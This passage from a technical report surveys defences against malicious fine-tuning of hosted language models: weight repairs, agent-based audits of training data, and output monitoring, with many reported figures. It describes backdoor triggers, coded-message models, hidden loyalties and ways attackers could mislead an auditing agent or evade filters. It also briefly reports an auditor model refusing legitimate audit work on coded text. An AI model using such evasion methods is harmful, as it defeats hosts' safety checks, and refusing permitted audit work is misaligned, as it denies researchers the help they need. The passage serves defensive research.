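If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the projection ĈΔW replaces the update; otherwise the update stays as it is. Hsu and colleagues use a faster approximation of Ĉ, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which did slightly better in their tests.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, the safety direction is V = (1, 0), and the customer's job changed the weights by ΔW = (3, 4). The projection keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, giving (3, 0). The update has length 5 and its projection has length 3, so the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6.

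| Threshold τ | Is 0.6 below it? | Update after Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | (3, 4) |
| 0.7 | Yes | (3, 0) |

With the higher threshold, the customer loses the whole second component, including anything useful the model learned there.

Safe LoRA's similarity test can show that an update lies outside the safety subspace, but not whether an update inside it helps or harms. In the same example, an update of (−5, 0) moves the model directly backwards along the safety direction, which is the damage that RESTA assumes. Its projection is also (−5, 0), so the similarity is 1 and Safe LoRA leaves the update unchanged at any threshold. An update and its exact opposite always get the same score, in the faster version too.

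Safe LoRA still did well in its developers' experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, then projected 7 of the updates, about 11 per cent. The harmful response rate, measured as the share of replies without a refusal phrase, fell from 45.5 to 8.8 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for the starting model. The summary quality score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had to project about 35 per cent of the updates, and the harmful response rate fell from 20.6 to 10.3 per cent.

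When the training data was entirely harmful, projecting every update cut Llama-2's rate from 95.8 to 3.0 per cent and returned its score for general conversation almost exactly to the starting model's. The repair may have erased most of what the job had done. That would be a good outcome for a malicious job, but it does not show that the method can separate safety from the customer's task.

Other researchers found Safe LoRA less reliable. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Safe LoRA lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate only from 47.2 to 46.8 per cent and slightly raised the rates of two other models. The result may depend on the threshold, which the host must choose for each model.

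### Merging selected layers with a safe model

SafeMERGE uses the same similarity test to choose layers, but blends the chosen layers with those of a safe adapter instead of projecting them. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, train this adapter on up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe replies. For each layer that falls below the threshold, the new update is

ΔW_merged = α ΔW_customer + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

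In the two-weight example, suppose the threshold is 0.7, α is 0.7 and the safe adapter's update is (2, 0). The merged update is 0.7 × (3, 4) + 0.3 × (2, 0) = (2.7, 2.8). The customer keeps most of the second component, which Safe LoRA would have deleted.

The host needs the aligned and unaligned weights, plus the safe adapter, which it can train once and reuse for every customer of the same starting model. The merging itself runs on an ordinary processor. These are the results after fine-tuning on school mathematics, using the 400 direct harmful requests that Lyu and colleagues wrote:

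| Model | Harmful response rate before the job | After the job | After SafeMERGE | Maths accuracy after the job | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Three of the four models ended up safer than they had been before the customer's job, because SafeMERGE's safe adapter adds new safety training as well as undoing damage. The experiments used only harmless customer data, so they show how well the method repairs accidental damage but not whether it can repair damage from a malicious job.

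The choice of layers strongly affects both accuracy and safety. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far the weights had moved, instead of by the similarity score, Llama-3.1's maths accuracy fell from 78.2 to 42.1 per cent and its harmful response rate fell only to 17.4 per cent. Large weight changes are often the ones through which the model learned the customer's task.

### Deleting or disturbing harmful weights

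Antidote tries to find the weights responsible for harmful answers and set them to zero. The host runs a set of harmful requests and answers through the fine-tuned model and scores each weight by its size times the strength of the signal that reaches it:

h_j = average over the harmful examples of |w_j| · ‖X_j‖

Here w_j is the weight and X_j is its input. The host then deletes the highest-scoring weights. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) used 2,000 harmful examples and usually deleted a fifth of the weights it considered. The method needs no unaligned twin and no further training, and it added about two minutes to a process that took 1.7 hours.

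Antidote reduced harmful responses modestly. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B their own safety training and then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 20 per cent of the data. Antidote reduced the harmful response rate from 79.4 to 64.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 95.2 to 93.4 per cent. On school mathematics, the harmful response rate fell from 77.8 to 65.3 per cent and accuracy from 21.9 to 16.1 per cent. On the film-review task, deleting more weights lowered the harmful response rate to 57.0 per cent but also lowered accuracy to 80.1 per cent. No host could responsibly release a model with any of these harmful response rates.

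It is also doubtful that Antidote finds harmful weights specifically. When Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues scored the weights using harmless examples, the average harmful response rate after the repair was 68.5 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent when they used harmful ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from deleting influential weights of any kind.

Random damage can have a similar effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned model and found that it became less harmful, but also much worse at the customer's task. Their method, Panacea, looks for a change ε that does more damage to harmful answers than to the task:

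max over w, and over ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of λ [h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w)

Here h is the loss on a set of harmful examples, g is the loss on the customer's data, ρ limits the size of the change and λ sets the balance between the two aims. For fixed weights w, the best change is a step in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest:

ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

When harmful examples made up 10 per cent of a school mathematics dataset, Panacea reduced the harmful response rate from 45.8 to 20.1 per cent for Llama-2-7B, from 37.8 to 10.7 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and from 12.5 to 5.2 per cent for Qwen-2-7B. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points for Qwen and rose slightly for the other two. The benefit was smaller on Meta's safety-trained version of Llama 2, where the harmful response rate fell from 47.2 to 35.7 per cent and accuracy fell from 20.0 to 17.2 per cent.

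Panacea needs access to the training run, although its subtitle calls it a "post-fine-tuning perturbation". It adds ε to the weights after training, but it also changes every step of the customer's training to prepare for this, using both the customer's data and the harmful examples. With that preparation alone, the rate for Llama-2-7B was still 44.3 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from adding ε. A host could calculate ε for any finished model, because the formula needs only the weights and some harmful examples, but Panacea's results come from models whose training had prepared them for it.

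### Retraining two layers

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, retrain only the two layers with the strongest influence on refusals. To find them, they take the starting model and scale the weights of one layer up and down by 10 or 20 per cent. Each time they count how many harmless but alarming prompts the model refuses, such as questions about how to "kill time". A layer's score is

κ = max over α in {0.1, 0.2} of (c⁺ − c⁻) / α

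where c⁺ and c⁻ are the numbers of refusals with the layer strengthened and weakened. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening layer 13 made the model refuse more often, with a score of +200, while strengthening the neighbouring layer 12 made it refuse less, with a score of −185.

In SLDR, the host trains a small repair adapter after the customer's fine-tuning job, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe replies. The adapter covers the layers with the highest and lowest scores, and the model applies it only when a request's activations are more similar to those of known harmful prompts than to those of known harmless ones. SLDR therefore combines repair with monitoring, whereas a defence called HyperSafe does not change the fine-tuned weights.

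Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, using data that was up to 20 per cent harmful. SLDR then reduced its average harmful response rate from 11.5 to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 92 per cent. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 49.4 to 0.1 per cent. On three other sets of harmful prompts, Llama's rates fell from between 11 and 16 per cent to below 2 per cent.

Applying the adapter selectively protects the customer's task. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues did this, accuracy at classifying news articles was 84.3 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent when they applied the adapter to every request. The case for choosing those two layers is weaker. On Qwen-2.5, training only the highest-scoring layer worked as well as training both. On Mistral, training all the layers except those two gave a harmful response rate of 0.2 per cent and almost the same accuracy.

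### A corrective job with very few examples

A corrective job applies ordinary fine-tuning to the customer's fine-tuned model, using a tiny file of refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues trained for ten epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing system security checks followed by a short refusal. An algorithm had chosen this example from 256 candidates because it best restored the original model's behaviour on harmful requests without changing the customer's task.

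| Customer's training data | Llama-3.1-8B: after job → after repair | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Examples giving the model a fully obedient identity | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| Database queries | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| Database queries and 100 harmful examples | 96.7% → 0.0% | 98.2% → 17.0% | 99.4% → 10.3% |

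Before any customer training, the three models' rates were 1.5, 23.6 and 12.1 per cent, so every repaired model was slightly safer than its starting model. Scores on the customers' tasks fell by 0.3 points at most. Adding more safety examples made the models only a little safer and began to hurt performance on the task.

How well the repair works depends on the example used. A version of Llama 2 complied with 95.2 per cent of harmful requests before repair. Two general refusals brought the rate to zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4 per cent and one about financial advice at 15.2 per cent.

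Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by analysing the gradient of the loss on a safety example. In each of four models, 20 directions accounted for between 86 and 95 per cent of the gradient's squared size. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped heavily with those for the whole set of candidates, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Many different refusals therefore change the weights in much the same way, so one example can replace hundreds. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps depends on the number of important directions, not on the size of the model. The proof concerns the loss on the safety examples, so it does not guarantee that the model will refuse other requests.

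The method also worked through a commercial interface. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on database queries through OpenAI's service, which raised its harmful response rate from zero to 12.4 per cent. A second fine-tuning job with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI allows, brought the rate back to zero, while the score on database queries fell from 100 to 99.8 per cent. A business customer can do the same on any service that accepts a fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job. However, the damage in this experiment was accidental, and repairing a model after a malicious job is a harder test.

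Zhang, Yuan and colleagues later tried to reproduce the method, with less success. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B after training on film reviews with 10 per cent harmful data. The harmful response rate fell from 11.4 to 3.9 per cent on prompts similar to the harmful training data, but it rose from 11.0 to 15.5 per cent on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests and also rose on two other sets of prompts. The original experiments had used the same 330 requests and reported complete recovery for Llama-3.1. The two teams used different judges and different customer data, which may explain part of the disagreement. Anyone who runs a corrective job should test the model afterwards on several sets of prompts, because a repair that looks complete on one set may have made the model worse on another.

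### Safety and task changes may overlap

A repair that moves the weights in a fixed direction works only if the customer's useful changes are mostly in other directions. The evidence is mixed. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that teaching refusals with LoRA changes the weights in a few directions, largely orthogonal to those the original model uses. This would explain why a repair can leave general abilities intact, but the customer's task may still use some of the directions that refusal training changes.

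RESTA's results suggest that the overlap varies between models. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that RESTA did not reduce Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics when the customer had trained an adapter. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, it cut Qwen-2.5's accuracy from 77.0 to 56.3 per cent, erasing nearly all the gain from fine-tuning, and reduced the harmful response rate only from 22.1 to 18.3 per cent.

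In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to fixed directions. They trained pairs of adapters in eight professional fields. The adapters in each pair differed only in whether the training data included safety examples, so subtracting one from the other gave the exact correction for that field. The corrections for different fields pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the one that made a medical adapter safe would do little for a legal one.

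This may not conflict with the finding that different refusals push the weights in similar ways, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhang, He and colleagues compared single training steps within one model. Arazzi and colleagues compared the end results of separate training runs, which can produce similar behaviour through different changes to the weights. Arazzi and colleagues also started from raw models with no safety training, so their corrections had to teach refusals from scratch. Repairing weakened refusals might need less variety.

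NeWTral trains a neural network on pairs of safe and unsafe adapters to translate an unsafe adapter into a safe one, tailoring the correction to each adapter. Across the models and fields tested, it reduced the average harmful response rate from about 70 to 13 per cent while keeping about 88 per cent of the adapter's specialist knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters downloaded from a public site. A platform that serves uploaded adapters could run it without any data, but someone must first train a translator for each base model, using many pairs of adapters. Adapters trained on a mixture of professional and safety data from the start did much better, with a harmful response rate of only 1.4 per cent.

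### Hidden triggers may survive

Most of these repairs target a general loss of refusals and may not remove a hidden trigger. Li and colleagues list persistence among attackers' aims, meaning that the hidden behaviour remains after later fine-tuning, merging or repair. In their experiments, defences designed for one stage of the process rarely stopped attacks from another stage.

In a more hopeful result from *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, then repaired them with their single refusal, which did not contain the trigger. With the trigger in the prompt, Llama-3.1's harmful response rate fell from 92.7 per cent to zero, Mistral's from 82.4 to 18.2 per cent and Qwen's from 92.7 to 10.6 per cent. The requests were in plain language, so the models could recognise them as harmful, and the repair only had to make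 their tendency to refuse outweigh the trigger's effect. The researchers also knew the trigger and so could test for it, which a host usually cannot do.

Repairs seem to work less well when requests take an unfamiliar form. After Zhang, Yuan and colleagues repaired Llama-3.1, it still gave harmful replies to 61.5 per cent of requests in a test that used Zulu, compared with 66.8 per cent before the repair. RESTA, using a safety direction estimated from English questions, cut the rate of harmful replies in Vietnamese from 53.6 to 27.4 per cent for adapters, but the starting model's rate was 10.2 per cent. Both results suggest that a repair based on plain English requests may not work on requests in a code that the customer taught the model, though neither experiment tested such a code.

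Attackers may also learn to evade a particular repair. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this about Safe LoRA, whose method is public, and Arazzi and colleagues exclude attackers who design an adapter to defeat their translator. Safe LoRA's similarity test seems an obvious risk because it cannot distinguish a helpful change inside the safety subspace from a harmful one.

### The customer can fine-tune again

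A repair restores refusals but does not stop a later fine-tuning job from removing them. If the provider accepts the repaired model as a starting point, a customer can train it on harmful data again. Ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's original safety training, and a repair based on one or ten refusals is unlikely to be harder to undo.

The host can make the repair the last step of every job, including jobs that start from a repaired model. Most of these methods need little extra computation, but repeated repairs could increasingly reduce performance on the customer's task. The host also has to prevent customers from accessing the unrepaired version. If customers can download the weights or use the checkpoints saved during training, a malicious one can choose a copy from before the repair.

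No such enforcement applies when a business customer runs the corrective job. If the company later updates its support assistant with another 1,000 dialogues, it has to run the corrective job again and retest both the assistant's refusals and its task performance. An honest company has a reason to do this, but a malicious one would skip it.

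## Testing a fine-tuned model before it is released

The host can test the finished model before releasing it. The cheapest way is to send every model the same harmful prompts. A more thorough way is to have an auditing agent (a language model with tools) read the training data and design tests based on it. Agents catch more malicious jobs, but they also raise false alarms. When nearly every customer is honest, these can easily outnumber the malicious jobs caught.

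### Fixed tests at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI scores each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm instructions, propaganda, sensitive data and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many examples in any one category, even if its overall failure rate is low. OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds or the number of test prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how unsafe a model could be and still pass.

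If a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed and suggests using them to choose extra training data. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations, because its categories may not cover everything that matters for a particular product.

Microsoft simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and checks its replies for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, the same four categories it uses for uploaded files. If harmful replies are too common, Microsoft withholds the model, tells the customer which categories the model failed and does not charge for the training run. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not, so a customer who disputes a failure has little evidence to cite.

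The fine-tuning test uses Azure's built-in safety metrics. In Microsoft's general tool for evaluating AI applications, one GPT-4o model sends the application adversarial prompts and another rates the risk in each reply, from very low to high. The fine-tuning test probably works similarly.

### How an unsafe model passes

A fixed test misses behaviour that depends on a hidden cue or code, because its prompts don't contain it. Egler and colleagues created eight malicious models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the service's checks did not stop them.

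In one audit, a malicious version of GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 0.7 per cent of Qi and colleagues' 330 requests under an ordinary system message, but to 31.3 per cent under the system message from its training data. The rate for unmodified GPT-4.1 was 5.3 per cent in a separate audit, so a host that tested only with the ordinary system message might have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer. For a malicious version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 10 per cent under an ordinary system message and 84 per cent under the one from its training data.

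*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes models with a hidden trigger. They produced the harmful behaviour in at least 99.7 per cent of tests with the trigger, but their rate of toxic replies to ordinary prompts was at most 0.5 per cent.

Fixed tests can also miss slight damage. In *CANARY* (2026), a test of the model's replies detected nothing until harmful medical advice made up 7.5 per cent of the training data. The test had only 30 prompts, so a model that answers 5 per cent of such prompts harmfully would still get a perfect score about one time in five.

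### An agent that reads the training data

Egler and colleagues' auditing agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to investigate one fine-tuning job and up to six tools:

- View individual training records.
- Get a summary of the whole dataset. A smaller model reads it 100 records at a time and copies out anything suspicious.
- Send the same prompt to the starting model and the fine-tuned model.
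- Run the fixed test of 330 harmful requests.
- Run a tailored version of that test, with a chosen system message, rewritten prompts and, if necessary, a step that decodes the replies before the judge sees them.
- Write and run Python code.

The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order. In a typical successful audit, it reads a few records and notices that they share an odd system message. It then asks both models a harmful question under that message, and only the fine-tuned one answers. The tailored test shows how widespread the problem is. Finally, the agent writes a report with its evidence and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, where 9 or 10 means critical. The host chooses the score at which it treats a job as malicious.

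The study used 13 fine-tuned models, all based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Of the eight malicious ones, two answered harmful requests under a particular system message and two communicated in coded messages. One was trained on a file with 1 per cent adversarial records. Two were trained on insecure computer code, in one case hidden behind a trigger. The last was trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model, with nothing visibly wrong in the data.

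The five harmless models were trained on everyday instructions from Alpaca, ordinary assistant replies from HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, which gives 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates. The last column, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of a malicious model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5.

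| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Queries to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training records only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Records and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Records, queries, fixed test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Records, queries, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
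| Records, queries, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Records, queries, tailored test, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Ten audits combined, records and queries | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

The agent's detection rate was 56.2 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, nearly three times its rate with the fixed test alone. At that setting, it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It worked out both codes from examples in the training data and then used them to question the models. It used the summary tool to find the 1 per cent of records that were adversarial. The number sequences were the hardest to catch, and when the agent did flag that job, it was often because it suspected a different attack.

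But that 1 per cent is a single false alarm. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 malicious audits and one harmless one. To avoid that false alarm, the host would have to raise the threshold to 10. Only 10 malicious audits scored that high, which is why detection falls from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent.

One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent. Even this range is too narrow, because the audits covered only five models, and the result could have been different with another five.

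Small sample sizes probably also explain the odd jump in the table from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent when the agent gained Python. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the same two sets of tools are less than one point apart, so the jump may come from a few audits of harmless models that happened to score near the top of the scale. The set with training records, queries and the tailored test looks like a safer choice because it has the highest AUROC and its detection rate hardly changes when the host allows no false alarms.

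In the combined version, ten agents audit the job separately, then another agent reads their conclusions, investigates further and gives the only score used. With just the training records and queries, this raised detection at zero false positives from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent.

Detection also depends on which model acts as the auditor. With training records and queries, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 per cent of malicious jobs at a 1 per cent false positive rate, compared with 20.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely drew out the harmful behaviour. Newer models may do better, but only if their own safeguards allow them to carry out the audit. Egler and colleagues could not use Claude Opus 4 because it refused to engage with coded text or weapons-related content.

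### How many alerts would be real

Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are malicious. Nobody outside the hosts knows the true proportion, but it is probably small. An agent that catches 56.2 per cent of malicious jobs would flag about 11 of the 20. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it would also flag about 100 of the 9,980 honest jobs. About one in ten of the roughly 111 alerts would point to a malicious job, and about nine malicious jobs would get through.

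In general, if a share π of jobs is malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, f matters far more than d. Here is the same calculation for several of the study's results, with one invented false positive rate in the last row:

| Audit | Malicious jobs caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
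|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test only, f = 1% | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| All tools, f = 1% | 11 | 100 | 10% |
| All tools, f = 5% | 12 | 499 | 2% |
| Combined audit, f = 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Combined audit, if f were 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A host could see false alarms even though the combined audit produced no false positives. If 100 audits of harmless models produce none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or about 300 false alarms on this service. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a researcher would need about 3,000 audits of harmless models without a false alarm, preferably each of a different model. A host could run such a test on its past jobs, but it would first have to establish which were harmless.

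### What to do with an alert

OpenAI and Microsoft block models that fail their fixed tests. If a host also blocked every model the agent flagged, it would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop 11 malicious ones. A person could review the alerts first. The agent's report makes this easier because it includes the suspicious records and the replies from both models. At half an hour each, 111 reviews would take about 56 hours.

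Some of the "false" alarms would be useful, because some of the fine-tuning jobs that Egler and colleagues labelled harmless had weakened the model's refusals. In one audit, the agent sent a lightly encoded request for ways to destroy property. The starting model decoded it and refused, while the version trained on Alpaca answered with a list. The Kashmiri model also sometimes failed to refuse, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Other high scores were less justified. The agent rated the protein model as dangerous because it judged that the training data contained false medical information.

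The host therefore has to decide separately whether the model is safe enough to release and whether the customer meant harm. If the model no longer refuses harmful requests but its data looks innocent, the host can repair it and test it again without accusing anyone. If the data contains a code or a trigger with no plausible business purpose, a person should review the evidence before the host releases the model or acts against the customer. If the case is doubtful, the host could release the model and monitor it more closely.

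A very persistent agent can get harmful answers out of almost any model, even an undamaged one, so the fairest evidence is a difference between the fine-tuned model and the starting model on the same prompts. In the audit of the model trained on number sequences, the agent gave a risk score of 6, even though the fine-tuned model's harmful response rate on the fixed test was 4.3 per cent, against 5.3 per cent for the starting model.

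Blocking one model may not stop an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 56.2 per cent chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 82 per cent. If the first confirmed detection closes the account, the attacker gets through only when the first attempt goes undetected, and the chance falls to 44 per cent.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. An audit that used only training records and queries took about 24 turns and several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Audits with more tools cost more, and for very small jobs an audit could cost more than the training. The combined version would cost at least $10 per job, so a host might run a single audit on every job and use the combined version only on the jobs that the first audit flags. This could remove some false alarms but would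 not catch any malicious jobs that the first audit missed.

### Misleading the auditor

An attacker who knows that an agent will read the dataset can write some of the data to mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to use data that the agent cannot understand, such as a subtler code or a trigger based on meaning instead of a fixed phrase. They also expect data meant to distract the agent or persuade it that the job is harmless. Their own attempts at distraction failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker could succeed.

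The fixed test does not have this second weakness, because it never reads the data. A host could therefore keep it as a separate check that the agent cannot overrule. It would also help to flag as suspicious any training record that addresses a reviewer, since an honest customer has little reason to include one.

### Auditing without the dataset

Most outside auditors and adapter platforms, and some hosts, cannot read the training dataset. When Egler and colleagues' agent could only query the two models, it detected malicious fine-tuning in 1.4 per cent of the audits where it was present, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a similar result for models with a narrow hidden loyalty to one politician. Text-only audits never exposed the behaviour unless the auditor already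 knew which politician the model favoured, but a model that read samples of the training data did flag poisoned records.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations, and not to admit it. An investigator agent with no access to the training data could chat with each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. Giving the agent the best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best text-based ones.

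These figures are not comparable with Egler and colleagues' detection rates. *AuditBench* included no harmless models, so it had no false positive rate, and the agent knew that every model had something to find. The success rate also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. On the hardest group, it averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. An ordinary chat interface may not allow the plain-text method.

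An auditor who can query the model from both before and after fine-tuning can also look for any systematic difference in the replies, instead of guessing which faults to test for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) that a language model describing such differences did about as well as a method based on the models' internal features.

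Token probabilities reveal more than text does. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, use them to find models that a poisoned dataset has taught to insert particular content, such as the name of a country, whenever they do one kind of task. The auditor needs to query both models but needs no weights or training data. In the first stage, the method gives both models the same text from each of 141 tasks and compares their predictions for the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

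½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is zero when the predictions are identical. The method averages it over each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences.

In the second stage, the method collects 90 replies from each model on each of those tasks. It flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of that model's replies but never in the starting model's. One poisoned model, for example, put "Guatemala" into 87 per cent of its verses.

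Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 harmless records and between 10 and 50 poisoned ones. The attack worked in 53 of them, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60 per cent of replies on the target task. The method identified the target task in 45 of those. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because harmless training had taught that model to keep writing "make sure". The auditor does not need the full set of token probabilities, since the first stage worked about as well with only the five most likely tokens.

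The shortlist was essential for avoiding false alarms. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. With so many tasks to search, some harmless phrase will usually pass the threshold. A host that adds tests to its own checks will also get more false alarms unless it makes each threshold stricter.

*Localize-and-Detect* also needs the target task to be in its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It searches for recurring phrases, so it is not designed to detect a general loss of refusals.

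*Diff Mining* (2026) also compares token probabilities, and reports that they can reveal a hidden training objective even on text unrelated to it.

A platform that has the weights but not the training data can compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) did this for the first few tokens of ordinary web text. An agent given the results identified the general purpose of the training in 91 per cent of 33 models, while an agent that could only send prompts managed 39 per cent, even with ten times as many queries. The traces come from training on a single narrow subject. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made them too weak for the agent to use reliably, and broad chat training left little or no trace. An attacker could therefore hide the training objective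 by adding unrelated text, and many legitimate datasets are also too varied for the method to work well.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace* compares a model's weight changes with those from fine-tuning jobs known to be harmful or harmless. When 5 per cent of the training data was harmful, its score separated harmful from harmless models with an average AUROC of 0.995 across four base models. The score did equally well when the comparison models had trained on the same prompts with refusals as the answers, so it did not depend only on the topic of the data. A platform could apply this method to an uploaded adapter if it had first trained enough reference models on the same base. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, so before using the score as a gate, the platform would need to measure the false positive rate at its chosen threshold on a large number of honest customers' adapters.

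## Monitoring the fine-tuned model in use

A test before release can miss a hidden behaviour because the tester does not know the cue or code that triggers it. Once the model is in service, an attacker has to send the cue to the host to get that behaviour, so monitoring gives the host evidence that no pre-release audit had. But the host has to judge each request almost immediately, and most requests come from honest users.

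A host can monitor the text of prompts and replies, the model's token probabilities, or its activations, while a business customer can usually monitor only the text. None of this monitoring helps once a customer downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

### Separate filters on prompts and replies

The simplest monitor is a text classifier separate from the fine-tuned model. A customer's training job changes the model's weights but not the classifier's, so the classifier works as well after a malicious job as before it. In *Beyond Training*, a review of 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) distinguishes safeguards inside the model, which fine-tuning removes, from controls on the platform around it, which can persist.

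Microsoft filters prompts and replies for both fine-tuned and original models. By default, its classifiers look for the same four categories of harm as its checks on training files and fine-tuned models, with the threshold at medium severity. Another classifier checks prompts for attempts to bypass the model's rules. When a filter blocks a request, the customer's software receives an error that includes the category.

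Filtering prompts lets the host block a harmful request without generating a reply. An innocent-looking prompt can still produce a harmful answer, which a filter on replies can catch. A hosted filter typically adds 50 to 100 milliseconds each time it runs. If the product displays replies word by word, the host must either hold back text until the filter has checked it or show it unchecked and risk having to withdraw it.

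These classifiers are limited by the kinds of harm and the languages they were trained on. Microsoft trained and tested its four main text categories in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Some harms are also specific to one business. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But it refused none of the requests designed to make it break fair-lending rules, and 95.8 per cent of its replies to them used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. The starting model already did poorly on this test, refusing 8.3 per cent of the requests and using such characteristics in 66.7 per cent of its replies. A hate-speech filter would probably miss discrimination in a politely worded loan rejection, so a lender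 would need its own filter.

A malicious customer can also evade a text classifier by teaching the model an encoding that the classifier cannot decode.

### Four monitors tested on encoded requests

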